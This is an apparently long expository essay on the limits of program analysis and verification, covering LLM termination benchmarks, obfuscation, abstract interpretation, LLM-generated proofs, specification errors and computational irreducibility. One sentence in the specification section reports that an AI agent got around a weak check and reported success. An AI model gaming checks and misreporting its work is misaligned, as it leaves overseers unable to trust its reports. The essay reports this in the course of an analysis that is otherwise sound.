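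The ranking is less certain than it looks. The score gives equal weight to four groups of programs, although one group has 34 programs and another has about 1,820. One wrong answer of "terminates" in the small group lowers the score by about 550 points, over three times the gap between GPT-5 and PROTON. The comparison also doesn't adjust for computing resources. The tools ran for at most 15 minutes on four processor cores, while the models gave many answers for each program on much more expensive hardware.

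A high score also doesn't mean that a model has proved anything. A correct "terminates" earns two points without any supporting argument, and such answers account for most of the available points. PROTON can also answer "terminates" without a proof. It uses a model checker to find infinite loops, and when that fails, it relies on what Sultan and colleagues call high-confidence checks for termination. UAutomizer divides a program's possible paths into groups and tries to show that no path can go on forever. A user who needs a guarantee might reasonably prefer UAutomizer to a system with a higher score.

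The gap between a correct answer and a proof is clearest in the witnesses. Nearly three-fifths of the time, GPT-5 and Claude correctly recognised that a program could run forever but gave a witness that failed the check. GPT-5 made no formatting errors and Claude made them in about 5% of cases, so most of the rejected witnesses described something the program could not do. Sultan and colleagues used only one checking tool, so slightly more witnesses might have passed in the competition, which accepts a witness if any of several tools confirms it.

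The graphs are awkward to write, which is part of the problem. Sultan and colleagues also asked models to state which inputs make a program run forever. In one program, a loop continues while y is positive and sets y to −x − 1 whenever x is negative. CWM, a model from Meta, correctly answered that the loop never ends if x < −1 and y > 0. On 40 short programs, Claude gave the exact condition in 87% of attempts and a valid graph in 80%. On 40 others involving products and squares, it gave the exact condition in 77% of attempts. In most of its errors there, the condition left out a check before the loop or covered only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

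Every model did worse on longer programs. The programs ranged from 45 to nearly 97,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and averaged about 6,000. Those that GPT-5 correctly classified as terminating averaged 4,422 tokens, while those it wrongly classified as terminating averaged 13,492. Length may not be the cause, since long programs also tend to have more complicated control flow. GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion but failed on 15% of programs with several threads.

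The competition publishes its programs, so models might have seen them during training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because models could state the conditions for non-termination in a format that doesn't appear online, and renaming variables made no difference. But the renaming test used a different collection of programs, and longer programs would be harder to memorise as well as to analyse. The evidence makes pure memorisation implausible, but it doesn't show how well the models would do on entirely new code.

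Language models can compete with specialised tools on termination but lag behind them on satisfiability. Sultan and colleagues find this interesting because termination is undecidable and satisfiability is decidable. But undecidability is a result about all programs, so it doesn't determine how hard the 2,328 programs in the test were. Sultan and colleagues suggest a better explanation, which is that SAT benchmarks are largely synthetic, while the SV-COMP programs come from a community of contributors and look more like ordinary verification problems.

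People have used later models to work on individual machines that they had failed to settle themselves. In September 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor claimed to have used GPT-6 and a system called Aristotle to solve 21 of the last 60 unsolved machines with two states and five symbols. Researchers in this field increasingly require a proof that Rocq or Lean can check, so a wrong argument from a model wastes their time but doesn't lead them to a false conclusion.

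### Programs built to be hard to analyse

Solvers and termination provers owe much of their success to programmers who want their code to work and usually want other people to understand it. Someone who wants to hide what a program does can deliberately avoid the patterns that tools rely on. Consider this function:

```
void locked(byte[] key) {
    if (Arrays.equals(expand(key), TARGET)) crash();
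}
```

Here `expand` is a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random key into a longer string that looks random. Suppose it turns a 128-bit key into a 256-bit string. The author can choose a secret key, expand it and store the result as `TARGET`, so that entering that key causes a crash. Or the author can choose all 256 bits of `TARGET` at random. At most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings can be produced from a key, so the chance that any key causes a crash is then at most 1 in 2¹²⁸.

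The two versions differ only in 256 random-looking bits. A tool that could usually tell whether the crash was reachable could also distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which such generators are designed to make infeasible. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, because a proof would also show that P differs from NP. But cryptographers have attacked the best designs for decades without success, and much of the world's encryption depends on them.

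If P differs from NP, an NP-completeness theorem implies that some inputs are hard, but these could be rare or difficult to find, so the theorem doesn't give an author a way to produce them. By contrast, almost every program that an author produces with a secure generator is hard to analyze, and the author knows the answer while the analyst does not.

Cryptographers have studied the limits of this kind of concealment. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still computes the same thing but its text reveals as little as possible. Ideally, having the text would be no more useful than being able to run the program. Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs that output a secret when given the text of any program that behaves as they do. Anyone who has an obfuscated version can therefore learn the secret by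 running it on its own text, but someone who can only run the program has no such text to give it.

Their theorem is also about all programs, so it doesn't rule out hiding a great deal in many of them. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. It requires that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient method can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to do this under assumptions that most cryptographers consider reasonable. Known constructions make programs far too slow for ordinary use, but they show that even an analyst who can use any efficient method may be unable to tell from a program's text how it was written.

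Success on typical programs is therefore weak evidence of success on programs from an adversary. The SV-COMP programs were not chosen to defeat language models, and Sultan and colleagues leave tests on adversarially rewritten code to future work. An adversary who has a copy of the analysis tool can also keep changing a program until the tool fails, without using cryptography. In either case, a sound tool can still return "unknown", and the recipient can refuse to run the program.

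## Decide what the analysis will give up

Every analysis tool for a general-purpose language gives up at least one of completeness, soundness, a guaranteed answer, coverage of all programs, or full automation. For example, a sound tool that returns "unknown" for some safe programs gives up completeness. For each concession, the table lists one method that makes it and the limit that forces it.

| What the tool gives up | Example of a method | Limit that forces it |
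|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Abstract interpretation | Both |
| Soundness | Bounded model checking | Mainly cost |
| A guaranteed answer | Abstraction refinement | Undecidability |
| Generality over programs | Type checking | Undecidability |
| Full automation | Interactive proof | Mainly cost |

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. An analyser that uses it runs a program on descriptions of values instead of actual values. Each description must cover every value that could occur, which keeps the analysis sound. It may also cover values that never occur, which makes the analysis incomplete.

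A parity analysis describes each number only as "even", "odd" or "unknown", and uses rules such as "even plus even is even". In the loop `search` from the running example, x starts at 4, which is even, and each round adds 2. By the rule, x is still "even" after a round, so the description doesn't change and the analysis can stop. It has proved that x is even in all infinitely many rounds, so the test for odd numbers in `findPair` never succeeds when `search` calls it.

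The same rules fail on x × (x + 1). One of two consecutive integers is always even, so their product is too. But if the analysis has no information about x, it multiplies "unknown" by "unknown" and gets "unknown". A program that would crash only if this product were odd never crashes, but the tool will raise a false alarm.

Intervals carry more information. Consider this loop:

```
int i = 0;
while (i < 100) {
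    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analysis starts with i in [0, 0]. One round of the loop gives [1, 1]. Since the value of i at the top of the loop may come from the start or from an earlier round, the analysis merges the two intervals into [0, 1]. The next pass gives [0, 2], and after 100 passes the interval is [0, 100]. It then stops growing, because the loop condition cuts it to [0, 99] and adding 1 gives [1, 100], which [0, 100] already covers. The loop ends only when i is at least 100, and the interval allows at most 100, so the analysis has proved that i is exactly 100 after the loop.

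If the loop instead ran until a user pressed a key, the interval would grow forever. The Cousots solved this with widening, which sets any bound that is still growing to infinity. In the original loop, widening turns [0, 1] into [0, ∞). The next pass again gives [1, 100], which lies inside [0, ∞), so the analysis can stop there, but one more pass without widening tightens the interval to [0, 100]. This is the same result as before, reached in three passes instead of about 100.

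Widening can also lose information for good. This program fills an array of 100 cells over and over:

```
int i = 0;
while (true) {
    a[i] = 1;                // cells 0 to 99
    i = i + 1;
    if (i == 100) i = 0;
}
```

The variable i never leaves the range 0 to 99. After widening, the analysis has i in [0, ∞), and removing the value 100 from the middle does not restore an upper bound. The tool therefore gives a false warning that the program may write outside the array.

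### Widening and merged calls

Analysers also lose information at function calls. Suppose a function returns n + 1, and a program calls it with 0 in one place and 1,000 in another. An analysis that treats the calls separately finds the results 1 and 1,001. Most tools merge at least some calling contexts. If a tool merges these two, it analyses the function once with n in [0, 1000] and finds only that each call returns a value in [1, 1001].

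An analysis that keeps the calls apart would still finish, provided that no function calls itself. But in a chain of 30 functions where each calls the next one twice, the last one has over 500 million calling contexts. Tool builders merge contexts because there can be too many to analyze separately, and they would have to do this even if halting were decidable.

Without widening, some analyses of programs that use whole numbers of any size would never finish, however fast the computer. With 32-bit numbers, every interval must eventually stop growing, but analyzing a loop that counts to two billion could take two billion passes, as many as running the loop. Widening is therefore still useful with 32-bit numbers, even though the analysis would eventually finish without it.

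Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* gives undecidability as the reason "some form of approximation is needed". This is right for programs without a memory limit, but the amount of computation exact analysis requires would be reason enough to approximate. Cousot and Cousot (2014) mention both difficulties, saying that widening was designed for infinite sets of descriptions and that inferring invariants has a very high complexity. An invariant is a statement that holds every time a program reaches a given point, such as "i is between 0 and 100".

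### Bounded checks and endless refinement

Bounded model checking gives up soundness. It uses a satisfiability solver to check only, say, the first 20 rounds of a loop. Every crash it finds is real, but if the array above had only 50 cells, the first bad write would come in round 51 and a 20-round check would miss it. The solver can also check whether any run could reach a 21st round. If none can, the 20-round check covers every run in full, so finding no crash proves that there is none.

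Armin Biere and colleagues introduced bounded model checking in 1999 for finite systems, such as hardware designs. They accepted a bound to get around state explosion, not undecidability, since all properties of such systems are decidable.

Abstraction refinement keeps soundness but may never answer. The tool starts with a coarse description of the program and looks for a path to a crash. If it finds one that the real program can't follow, it adds just enough detail to rule that path out and tries again. Here is a program on which this can go wrong:

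```
int x = 0, y = 0;
while (keyPressed()) { x++; y++; }
while (x > 0)        { x--; y--; }
if (y != 0) crash();
```

The crash is unreachable because x and y are always equal. A tool might rule out the path with no key presses by recording that both variables are 0, then the path with one key press by recording that both are 1, and so on without end. If it happened to try "x = y", it would finish at once. In the memoir *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) calls refinement "great when it works" but notes that it can diverge in this way. No fix can work for every program, because reachability is undecidable when numbers are unbounded.

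### Narrower questions and narrower languages

Another option is to accept only questions in a simple logical language. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about whole numbers that uses addition and comparison but never multiplies two variables. If statements may multiply variables, the problem becomes undecidable.

Presburger's restriction makes the problem decidable, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Many tools therefore also avoid "for every" and "there exists", which lowers the problem's complexity to NP-complete.

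SMT solvers, which extend satisfiability solvers with arithmetic and other theories, work well on such restricted questions. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, they are predictable enough for Amazon Web Services (AWS) to run them a billion times a day in its storage security controls. They are much less predictable when programmers use them to prove more general properties. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable or reordering assumptions can cause a previously successful proof to fail or time out. Engineers on a verified AWS authorisation system found that this fragility grew with the code until it delayed deployments.

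Type checking restricts the programs instead of the questions. A Java compiler rejects this function:

```
int five() {
    if (findPair(28) == 23) return 5;
    return "five";
}
```

`findPair(28)` is 23, so the function always returns the integer 5. The compiler still rejects it, because the last line returns text in a function declared to return an integer. If we change that line to `return 0;`, the compiler accepts the function, although it computes the same thing as before.

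Type checking does not contradict Rice's theorem. Whether a program follows the typing rules depends on how its text is written, so the property is not semantic and can be decidable. The type checker doesn't decide semantic properties, such as whether a function always returns an integer. It accepts only programs that have the property, but it also rejects some that have it. Programmers lose little, because every computable function can be computed by some program that the checker accepts.

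A property of a program's text can still be undecidable if the rules that define it are complicated enough. Radu Grigore proved in 2017 that Java's rules for when one type counts as a special case of another are that complicated, though the programs in his proof look nothing like ordinary Java.

### Finding an assertion and checking one

Many people in the field believe that program analysis is harder than verification, because an analyser must find a true statement about a program while a verifier only checks a given one. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalised and proved this in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. In their model, an analyser takes a program and returns one assertion from a fixed set. A verifier takes a program and an assertion and answers "true" or "don't know".

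They first proved a version of Rice's theorem for both analysers and verifiers. If the assertions are nontrivial and depend only on what a program computes, no sound analyser can always return the strongest true one, and no sound verifier can confirm every true one.

One can use any analyser as a verifier by checking whether its result implies the assertion in question. If there are only finitely many possible assertions, one can also use a verifier as an analyser, by trying every assertion and keeping the strongest one it confirms. The verifier must behave reasonably for this to work. For example, it should confirm "x is positive or zero" whenever it confirms "x is positive".

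The second conversion can fail when there are infinitely many assertions. One example is the set containing "halts on input 0 within n steps" for every n, plus one assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check each halting assertion by running the program for n steps, and can always accept the trivial one. An equivalent analyser would have to return the exact number of steps if the program halts on input 0 and the trivial assertion if it doesn't, so it would solve the halting problem.

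Cousot and colleagues state this result for every infinite set of assertions, which is too strong. Their proof covers only the example above, and the result fails for an infinite set of trivially true assertions, since an analyser can return any of them. But one example is enough to show that analysis is harder in general.

The theorem compares what is computable, without considering time or memory, so it doesn't show how much harder analysis is on a real machine. For intervals of 32-bit numbers, a binary search for each end finds the strongest interval that a reasonable verifier will confirm. This takes about 64 checks, whereas trying every interval would take about nine quintillion.

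### What complete proofs used to cost

Interactive proof gives up automation. A person writes the proof, often including the invariants, and a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle checks it. A program that lists all proofs would eventually reach any proof that exists, so the person is needed because that search would take far too long, not because of undecidability.

Two projects set the standard for what can be proved about real software. The seL4 project proved that the C code of an operating system kernel behaves as its specification requires. The CompCert compiler comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source does. Donaldson gives the sizes in the table, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the effort figures.

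| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | About 6,000 lines of Coq |
| Main proof | About 165,000 lines of Isabelle | About 32,000 lines of Coq |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 19 | 5 |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | About 3 person-years |

Later changes were expensive too. Adding one feature to seL4 meant about another person-year of proof work.

These proofs take a lot of work, but the work doesn't seem to grow exponentially, as it does in complexity theorems. One study of seL4 and other large proofs, which Donaldson cites, found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement it proved. The study could only measure finished proofs, so it is weak evidence about programs that nobody has verified. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the small number of verified systems to manual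 proof effort more than to any limit in the theory.

### Proofs written by language models

That explanation became testable when language models learned to write proofs. They did poorly at first. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 proved only 20% of a set of seL4 theorems, although nearly 40% of them could be proved in one line. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, report a 53.88% success rate on seL4 theorems.

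Later work moved from proving single theorems to verifying whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. Their instructions to Claude had a median length of 13 words, and many just told it to finish a particular proof. In the longer ones, the researchers chose which abstraction it should use.

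Even if both researchers worked on all 102 days, they spent little more than half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison favors the new method, since xv6 is a simpler kernel and the seL4 team had to develop much of its own method. The $3,000 also excludes the researchers' salaries.

Other projects report savings of very different sizes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that the cost of verified security software fell by a factor of 20 to 40 when AI agents wrote the code and annotations. Theorem Labs, by its own estimate, achieved a factor of 350 in *lf-lean*, which translated 1,276 statements from a textbook between two proof assistants, but the work was repetitive and started from an existing version of every statement. In Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Claude proved one step of a compiler correct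 without any human-written proof code, but it could adapt a proof that experts had spent several months writing for a related step.

The *Vero* (2026) benchmark tests agents on 43 whole code repositories. When it had to write both code and proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting fully solved 27, at about $106 per solved repository. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight, at $248 each. More than half of the recorded spending is an estimate, so only large cost differences are meaningful. The agents also proved many individual properties in the repositories they failed to complete.

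A language model is a program, so undecidability and complexity bounds apply to it. Pressler's *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* argues that these limits apply equally to humans and machines. Models have sharply cut the cost of verifying kernels and compilers, which they could not have done if one of these limits had determined that cost, so the main expense must have been skilled labour.

Where a limit does apply, language models have changed much less. Donaldson expects AI to help with fragile proofs and missing tools, but he points out that a language model "cannot make the state space of a system smaller". *Specula* (2026) used AI to write and check formal models of 48 software systems, at a median cost of $57 per system. Such models normally take experts months to write. But a conventional model checker still did the state search, and it had to visit 393 million distinct states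 for one module. Donaldson suspects that language models do well at proofs because writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a hard instance of an NP-complete problem.

### What a finished proof leaves open

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Suppose `isPrime` is specified to return true when no number from 2 to n − 1 divides n. Pressler's original function, which treats 1 as a prime, meets this specification, and a proof assistant would certify it. A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that `findPair` never crash, a function that always returns 0 satisfies it.

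Errors like these survive in practice. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an AI agent that swapped two fields while deriving keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins. The software passed every proof, but its first encrypted packet failed in a test against OpenSSH, a standard implementation. An agent in the same project also got around a weak check and reported success.

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) claims that proofs remove any need to examine the verified code of a compiler that Claude wrote. That is reasonable only if the specification is right. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes the remaining problem, which is that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce, but that alone has not reduced the work needed to trust them.

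AI can also write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) writes them for about $0.62 per program, while specifying and verifying one parser for security certificates by hand took five months. But if a tool works out the specification from the code, the specification may describe what the code does, including its mistakes. Donaldson advises particular care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof.

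The other gap is between the proof's model of the world and the world itself. The original seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs and found errors in every one, including CompCert, whose errors were in parts that its proof did not cover. *who watches the watchers* reports a similar case in lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. A 156-byte file could crash it by claiming to contain several exabytes of data, because nobody had verified the part that reads the archive's header. Tests can narrow this gap, and the xv6 researchers tested whether their model of the processor matched its behaviour.

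### The argument from social processes

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail, mostly for reasons unrelated to computability or complexity. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, use it and connect it with other results. Even so, Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. Nobody, they argued, will read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so nobody will find its flaws or have good reason to believe it.

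They added that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". Real requirements are also long. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Requirements keep changing too, and the verifiers might have to start again after each change.

The argument annoyed many supporters of verification. Edsger Dijkstra called an early version "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A more useful reply is that nobody has to read a machine-checked proof. People need to read the specification and trust the checker, which they can test on many other proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* reports that seL4's simplest abstract specification has about 3,000 lines, against more than 100,000 lines of proof. People can feasibly read 3,000 lines, but that is still almost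 a third the length of the C code, which supports De Millo and colleagues' complaint that real specifications are enormous.

Adding one new feature to seL4 took a person-year, which supports their warning about changes. Donaldson thinks this objection will be much weaker if language models can repair proofs automatically, and he cites growing evidence that they can.

In their one argument from complexity theory, De Millo and colleagues cited Meyer's result that a computer for deciding certain logical statements would have to fill the universe, and they saw no reason to expect proofs about programs to be shorter. But that result does not establish how long a proof for a particular program must be. The CompCert and seL4 projects have since completed long proofs of this kind.

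Nobody has found a way to remove the informal step of checking that a specification matches what its users wanted. This check is not a decision problem, because what the users wanted exists only in their heads, so the theorems on undecidability and intractability don't apply to it. De Millo and colleagues also warned that a proof has value only if the program and specification come from independent sources, which is a good reason to be wary of AI systems that write both.

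Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs large language models for their users. This software has an unusually clean specification, because a model's weights and the text so far mathematically determine exactly what the network should compute. The goal is to prove that heavily optimised code computes the same thing. Such a proof would not show whether the network's answers are true or safe.

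## Predict one run instead of all runs

Prediction can concern a single run of a program, whereas verification has to cover every run. Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ combined states, but a run of a million steps passes through at most about a million of them. If the starting state and inputs are known, running the program shows what it does in its first t steps and takes about t steps of computation. This kind of prediction is therefore decidable and does not require time exponential in t. The remaining question is whether a shortcut can give the answer sooner.

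### A rule with a shortcut

Cellular automata are simple enough to make that question precise. An elementary cellular automaton is an endless row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. All cells update at once, and a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

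Here are two of them, each starting from a single 1, with dots for zeros:

```
step   Rule 90            Rule 110
0      .......1.......    .......1
1      ......1.1......    ......11
2      .....1...1.....    .....111
3      ....1.1.1.1....    ....11.1
4      ...1.......1...    ...11111
5      ..1.1.....1.1..    ..11...1
6      .1...1...1...1.    .111..11
7      1.1.1.1.1.1.1.1    11.1.111
```

A cell's value at step t depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on. Finding it by simulation takes t² updates, or a trillion for a million steps. Griffeath and Moore point out in *Life Without Death is P-complete* that a parallel computer that updates many cells at once needs only about t steps.

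Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After two steps, it is 1 if the sum of the cells two places to its left and right, plus twice its own original value, is odd. Twice a value is always even, so the cell's own value has no effect, and the cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells two places away was 1. The same cancellation works for 4 steps and cells 4 places away, and for 8, 16 and every other power of two.

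A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps are enough. A cell's value after a million steps depends on only 2⁷ = 128 cells of the starting row, and it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Other step counts can require more cells, but the value after t steps never depends on more than t + 1 cells, which is far fewer than the t² updates needed to simulate every step. If the starting row has a single 1, finding a cell's value takes about as many operations as t has binary digits.

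### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that many systems cannot be predicted faster than they run. He reasoned that a computer making such a prediction has to carry out more sophisticated computations than the system does. But some systems are universal, meaning that they can emulate any Turing machine, and no computer can carry out more sophisticated computations than these systems can. Wolfram concluded that only direct simulation or observation can show what such a system will do, and he called this property computational irreducibility. His 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* defines a system as computationally irreducible if predicting its behavior requires almost as many steps as the system itself takes.

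The argument resembles the proof that no method can decide bounded halting much faster than simulation for every program. But universality alone does not support it, because a universal system may simulate other machines very slowly. Suppose an automaton needed 2ⁿ steps to carry out n steps of a Turing machine. A shortcut that predicted 2ⁿ steps of the automaton in n steps would be exponentially faster than running the automaton but no faster than running the Turing machine, so it would contradict no theorem. Wolfram assumes that universal automata are not this slow, but nobody proved this for Rule 110 until 2006.

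### What the Rule 110 theorem excludes

In Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Cook had earlier proved that Rule 110 can emulate any Turing machine, given a starting row that encodes the machine and its tape between two endlessly repeating patterns. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that this emulation takes only polynomial time, not exponential time as researchers had first assumed, and therefore that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete.

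P-completeness concerns whether parallel computers can solve a problem much faster. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input size. For an input of a million symbols, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400. A problem in P is P-complete if every problem in P reduces to it by a translation that is easy to run in parallel. If one P-complete problem were in NC, P would equal NC, which most theorists doubt. The standard example is computing a Boolean circuit's output from its inputs, which seems to require working through the circuit level by level.

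If a starting row has a short description, the Rule 90 shortcut takes time polynomial in the number of digits of t. No method can do this for every such row under Rule 110, whether or not P equals NC. Such a method would solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

Neither result rules out smaller savings. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata that take nᵏ steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine, where k can be chosen freely. Predicting these automata is still P-complete. With k = 3, someone who recognised the Turing machine encoded in the starting row could run it for 100 steps instead of running the automaton for a million.

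Every rule also has a modest shortcut. A table covering all 16.8 million possible rows of 24 cells can give the middle eight cells eight steps later, so each lookup replaces 64 cell updates. "Almost as many steps" must therefore allow for some savings, but Wolfram doesn't specify how much.

| Notion | What it excludes | What it assumes | Does it apply to one fixed starting row? |
|---|---|---|---|
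| Computational irreducibility | Any method much faster than the system itself | No agreed definition | Yes |
| P-completeness | Enormous gains from parallel computers | P differs from NC | No |
| Time hierarchy theorem | Time polynomial in the digits of t | Nothing | No |

The last column matters to anyone predicting a particular system. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that complexity classes don't apply to a single run, but that one can still ask whether that run has a shortcut. The theorems about Rule 110 concern methods that work for all starting rows. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, therefore goes too far when it infers from Rule 110's universality that computing a cell requires simulating every step in sequence.

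### What happens eventually

Whether `search` ever stops is a much harder question than whether it stops within a thousand rounds. For cellular automata, it is likewise much harder to predict what happens eventually than what happens by step t. Griffeath and Moore proved results about both kinds of question for one rule, Life Without Death. On a square grid, a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and then stays on.

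Some starting patterns produce ladders, which are narrow strips that grow in a straight line. Griffeath and Moore found ways to start, turn and delay ladders, and used them as wires, where a ladder's presence means "true". If ladder a runs into the side of ladder b, it stops. Ladder a therefore gets through only if b is absent, so the crossing computes "a and not b". These gates, together with ladders that are always present, are enough to build any Boolean circuit, so predicting the grid for t steps is P-complete.

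With a repeating background, Griffeath and Moore could build an endless circuit that emulates a Turing machine and stops changing if and only if the machine halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every such starting pattern, whether the grid ever stops changing. For a finite pattern on an otherwise empty grid, they proved only that deciding whether it grows forever is at least as hard as every problem in P, though they suspected this question might be undecidable too.

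The eventual behavior of an automaton with finitely many cells is decidable, as it is for any machine with finite memory, but Wolfram noted in a 1985 paper that determining it is PSPACE-complete if the rule is universal.

Moore's *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) compares undecidability with chaos, the more familiar obstacle to prediction. In his example of chaos, the state is an endless string of digits, and each step shifts the string one place. An error in the hundredth digit becomes an error in the first digit after 99 steps. But prediction is trivial for someone who knows all the digits, because the digit that will come first after t steps is already t places along.

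Moore then let each step also rewrite a few digits and shift the string in either direction, which is enough to emulate a Turing machine. Even someone who knows every digit now has no general method to decide whether the system ever enters a given region or returns to its starting state. Moore showed that a single particle bouncing between suitably placed mirrors, some of them parabolic, can behave this way.

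The particle's exact position stores the machine's tape, so undecidability requires unlimited precision. A tape with 100 cells on each side of the reading head requires positions accurate to about 10⁻³⁰ of the apparatus's width, which is far smaller than a proton if the apparatus is a metre wide. Moore's theorem applies to idealised mechanics, much as Turing's applies to machines with unlimited memory.

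### Predicting the large-scale pattern

People rarely need to know every detail of a system's future. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether elementary automata become easier to predict when some detail is ignored. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, deliberately losing information. They then looked for a new automaton that takes one step on the symbols for every N steps of the original. Its symbols had to match those obtained from the original's blocks exactly, whatever the starting row.

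Such an automaton exists only if any two rows with the same symbols still have the same symbols N steps later. Most ways of assigning symbols fail this test, so Israeli and Goldenfeld searched by computer. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of labelling the blocks 0 or 1 (65,534 labellings for four cells). They also tried merging two blocks into one symbol, then merging whatever else the test required.

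They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and with the 12 variants of these that swap left with right, 0 with 1, or both. In a longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspected that larger blocks would work for these 16 rules.

Rule 146 is the best example among the elementary rules. Its patterns look random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld thought it might be irreducible. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with 1 if all three cells were 1, and with 0 otherwise. The resulting symbols follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. This works because under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink by one cell at each end each step, so anyone can predict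 when a stretch will disappear without following the random-looking cells around it.

The total of 240 makes this method look more helpful with hard rules than it is. Many of the 256 rules were easy to predict anyway, and the new automaton may be as hard to predict as the old one. With blocks of six cells, for example, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced Rule 110 from 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols, which hardly simplifies it. They also replaced the block 01010 with 1 and all other blocks with 0, which reduced Rule 110 to a rule under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the new rule can only be used to predict that 01010 won't appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this reduction is trivial.

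Israeli and Goldenfeld had more success with a universal automaton that has 14 possible values per cell. They filled in the entries its designers had left open in the rule table by having the cell keep its value. By grouping cells in pairs, they found a four-symbol description that never changes and records three kinds of lasting structure. It omits the more complicated activity, including the computation.

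Physics has more useful cases, such as lattice gases, in which particles move and collide on a grid. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves that predicting the particles exactly is P-complete for two standard models. But in one of these models, the average motion of many particles approximately follows the equations of fluid flow, so physicists can predict a current without tracking individual particles. They usually still have to solve the equations step by step, but with far fewer steps and variables than a simulation of every particle would need.

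A coarse description helps only if it keeps what the analyst wants to know. If Rule 110 is emulating a program that tests whether a number is prime, the answer may depend on a few cells, and a description that merges those cells with others will lose the answer.

### Irreducibility as a general explanation

Wolfram proposes irreducibility as a reason many natural systems are hard to predict, but few systems have been proved irreducible. His 1985 paper describes four of its seven pictured patterns as "probably" irreducible and says that most chaotic systems "are expected" to be. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one elementary rule proved irreducible, Rule 110, and they inferred its irreducibility from its universality. Rule 30 is a standard example of irreducibility, but *A Dissection of NKS* (2013) says only that it has no shortcut "as far as anyone knows".

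Part of the difficulty is defining irreducibility. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) calls Wolfram's definition appealing but not robust, and proposes a formal one. Under it, a function f is irreducible if any machine that computes f(n) must follow roughly the same path as one that computes f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), so no machine can be faster than an efficient step-by-step calculation. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) restates this definition but offers only "candidates" for functions that meet it. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) objects that it is unclear how many functions do.

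A rule's apparent simplicity also doesn't show how hard the rule is to predict. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies a majority rule under which cells that turn on stay on. In one dimension, predicting it is in NL, a class inside NC, so parallel computers can speed up the prediction greatly. But a two-dimensional automaton built from the same rule has a P-complete prediction problem.

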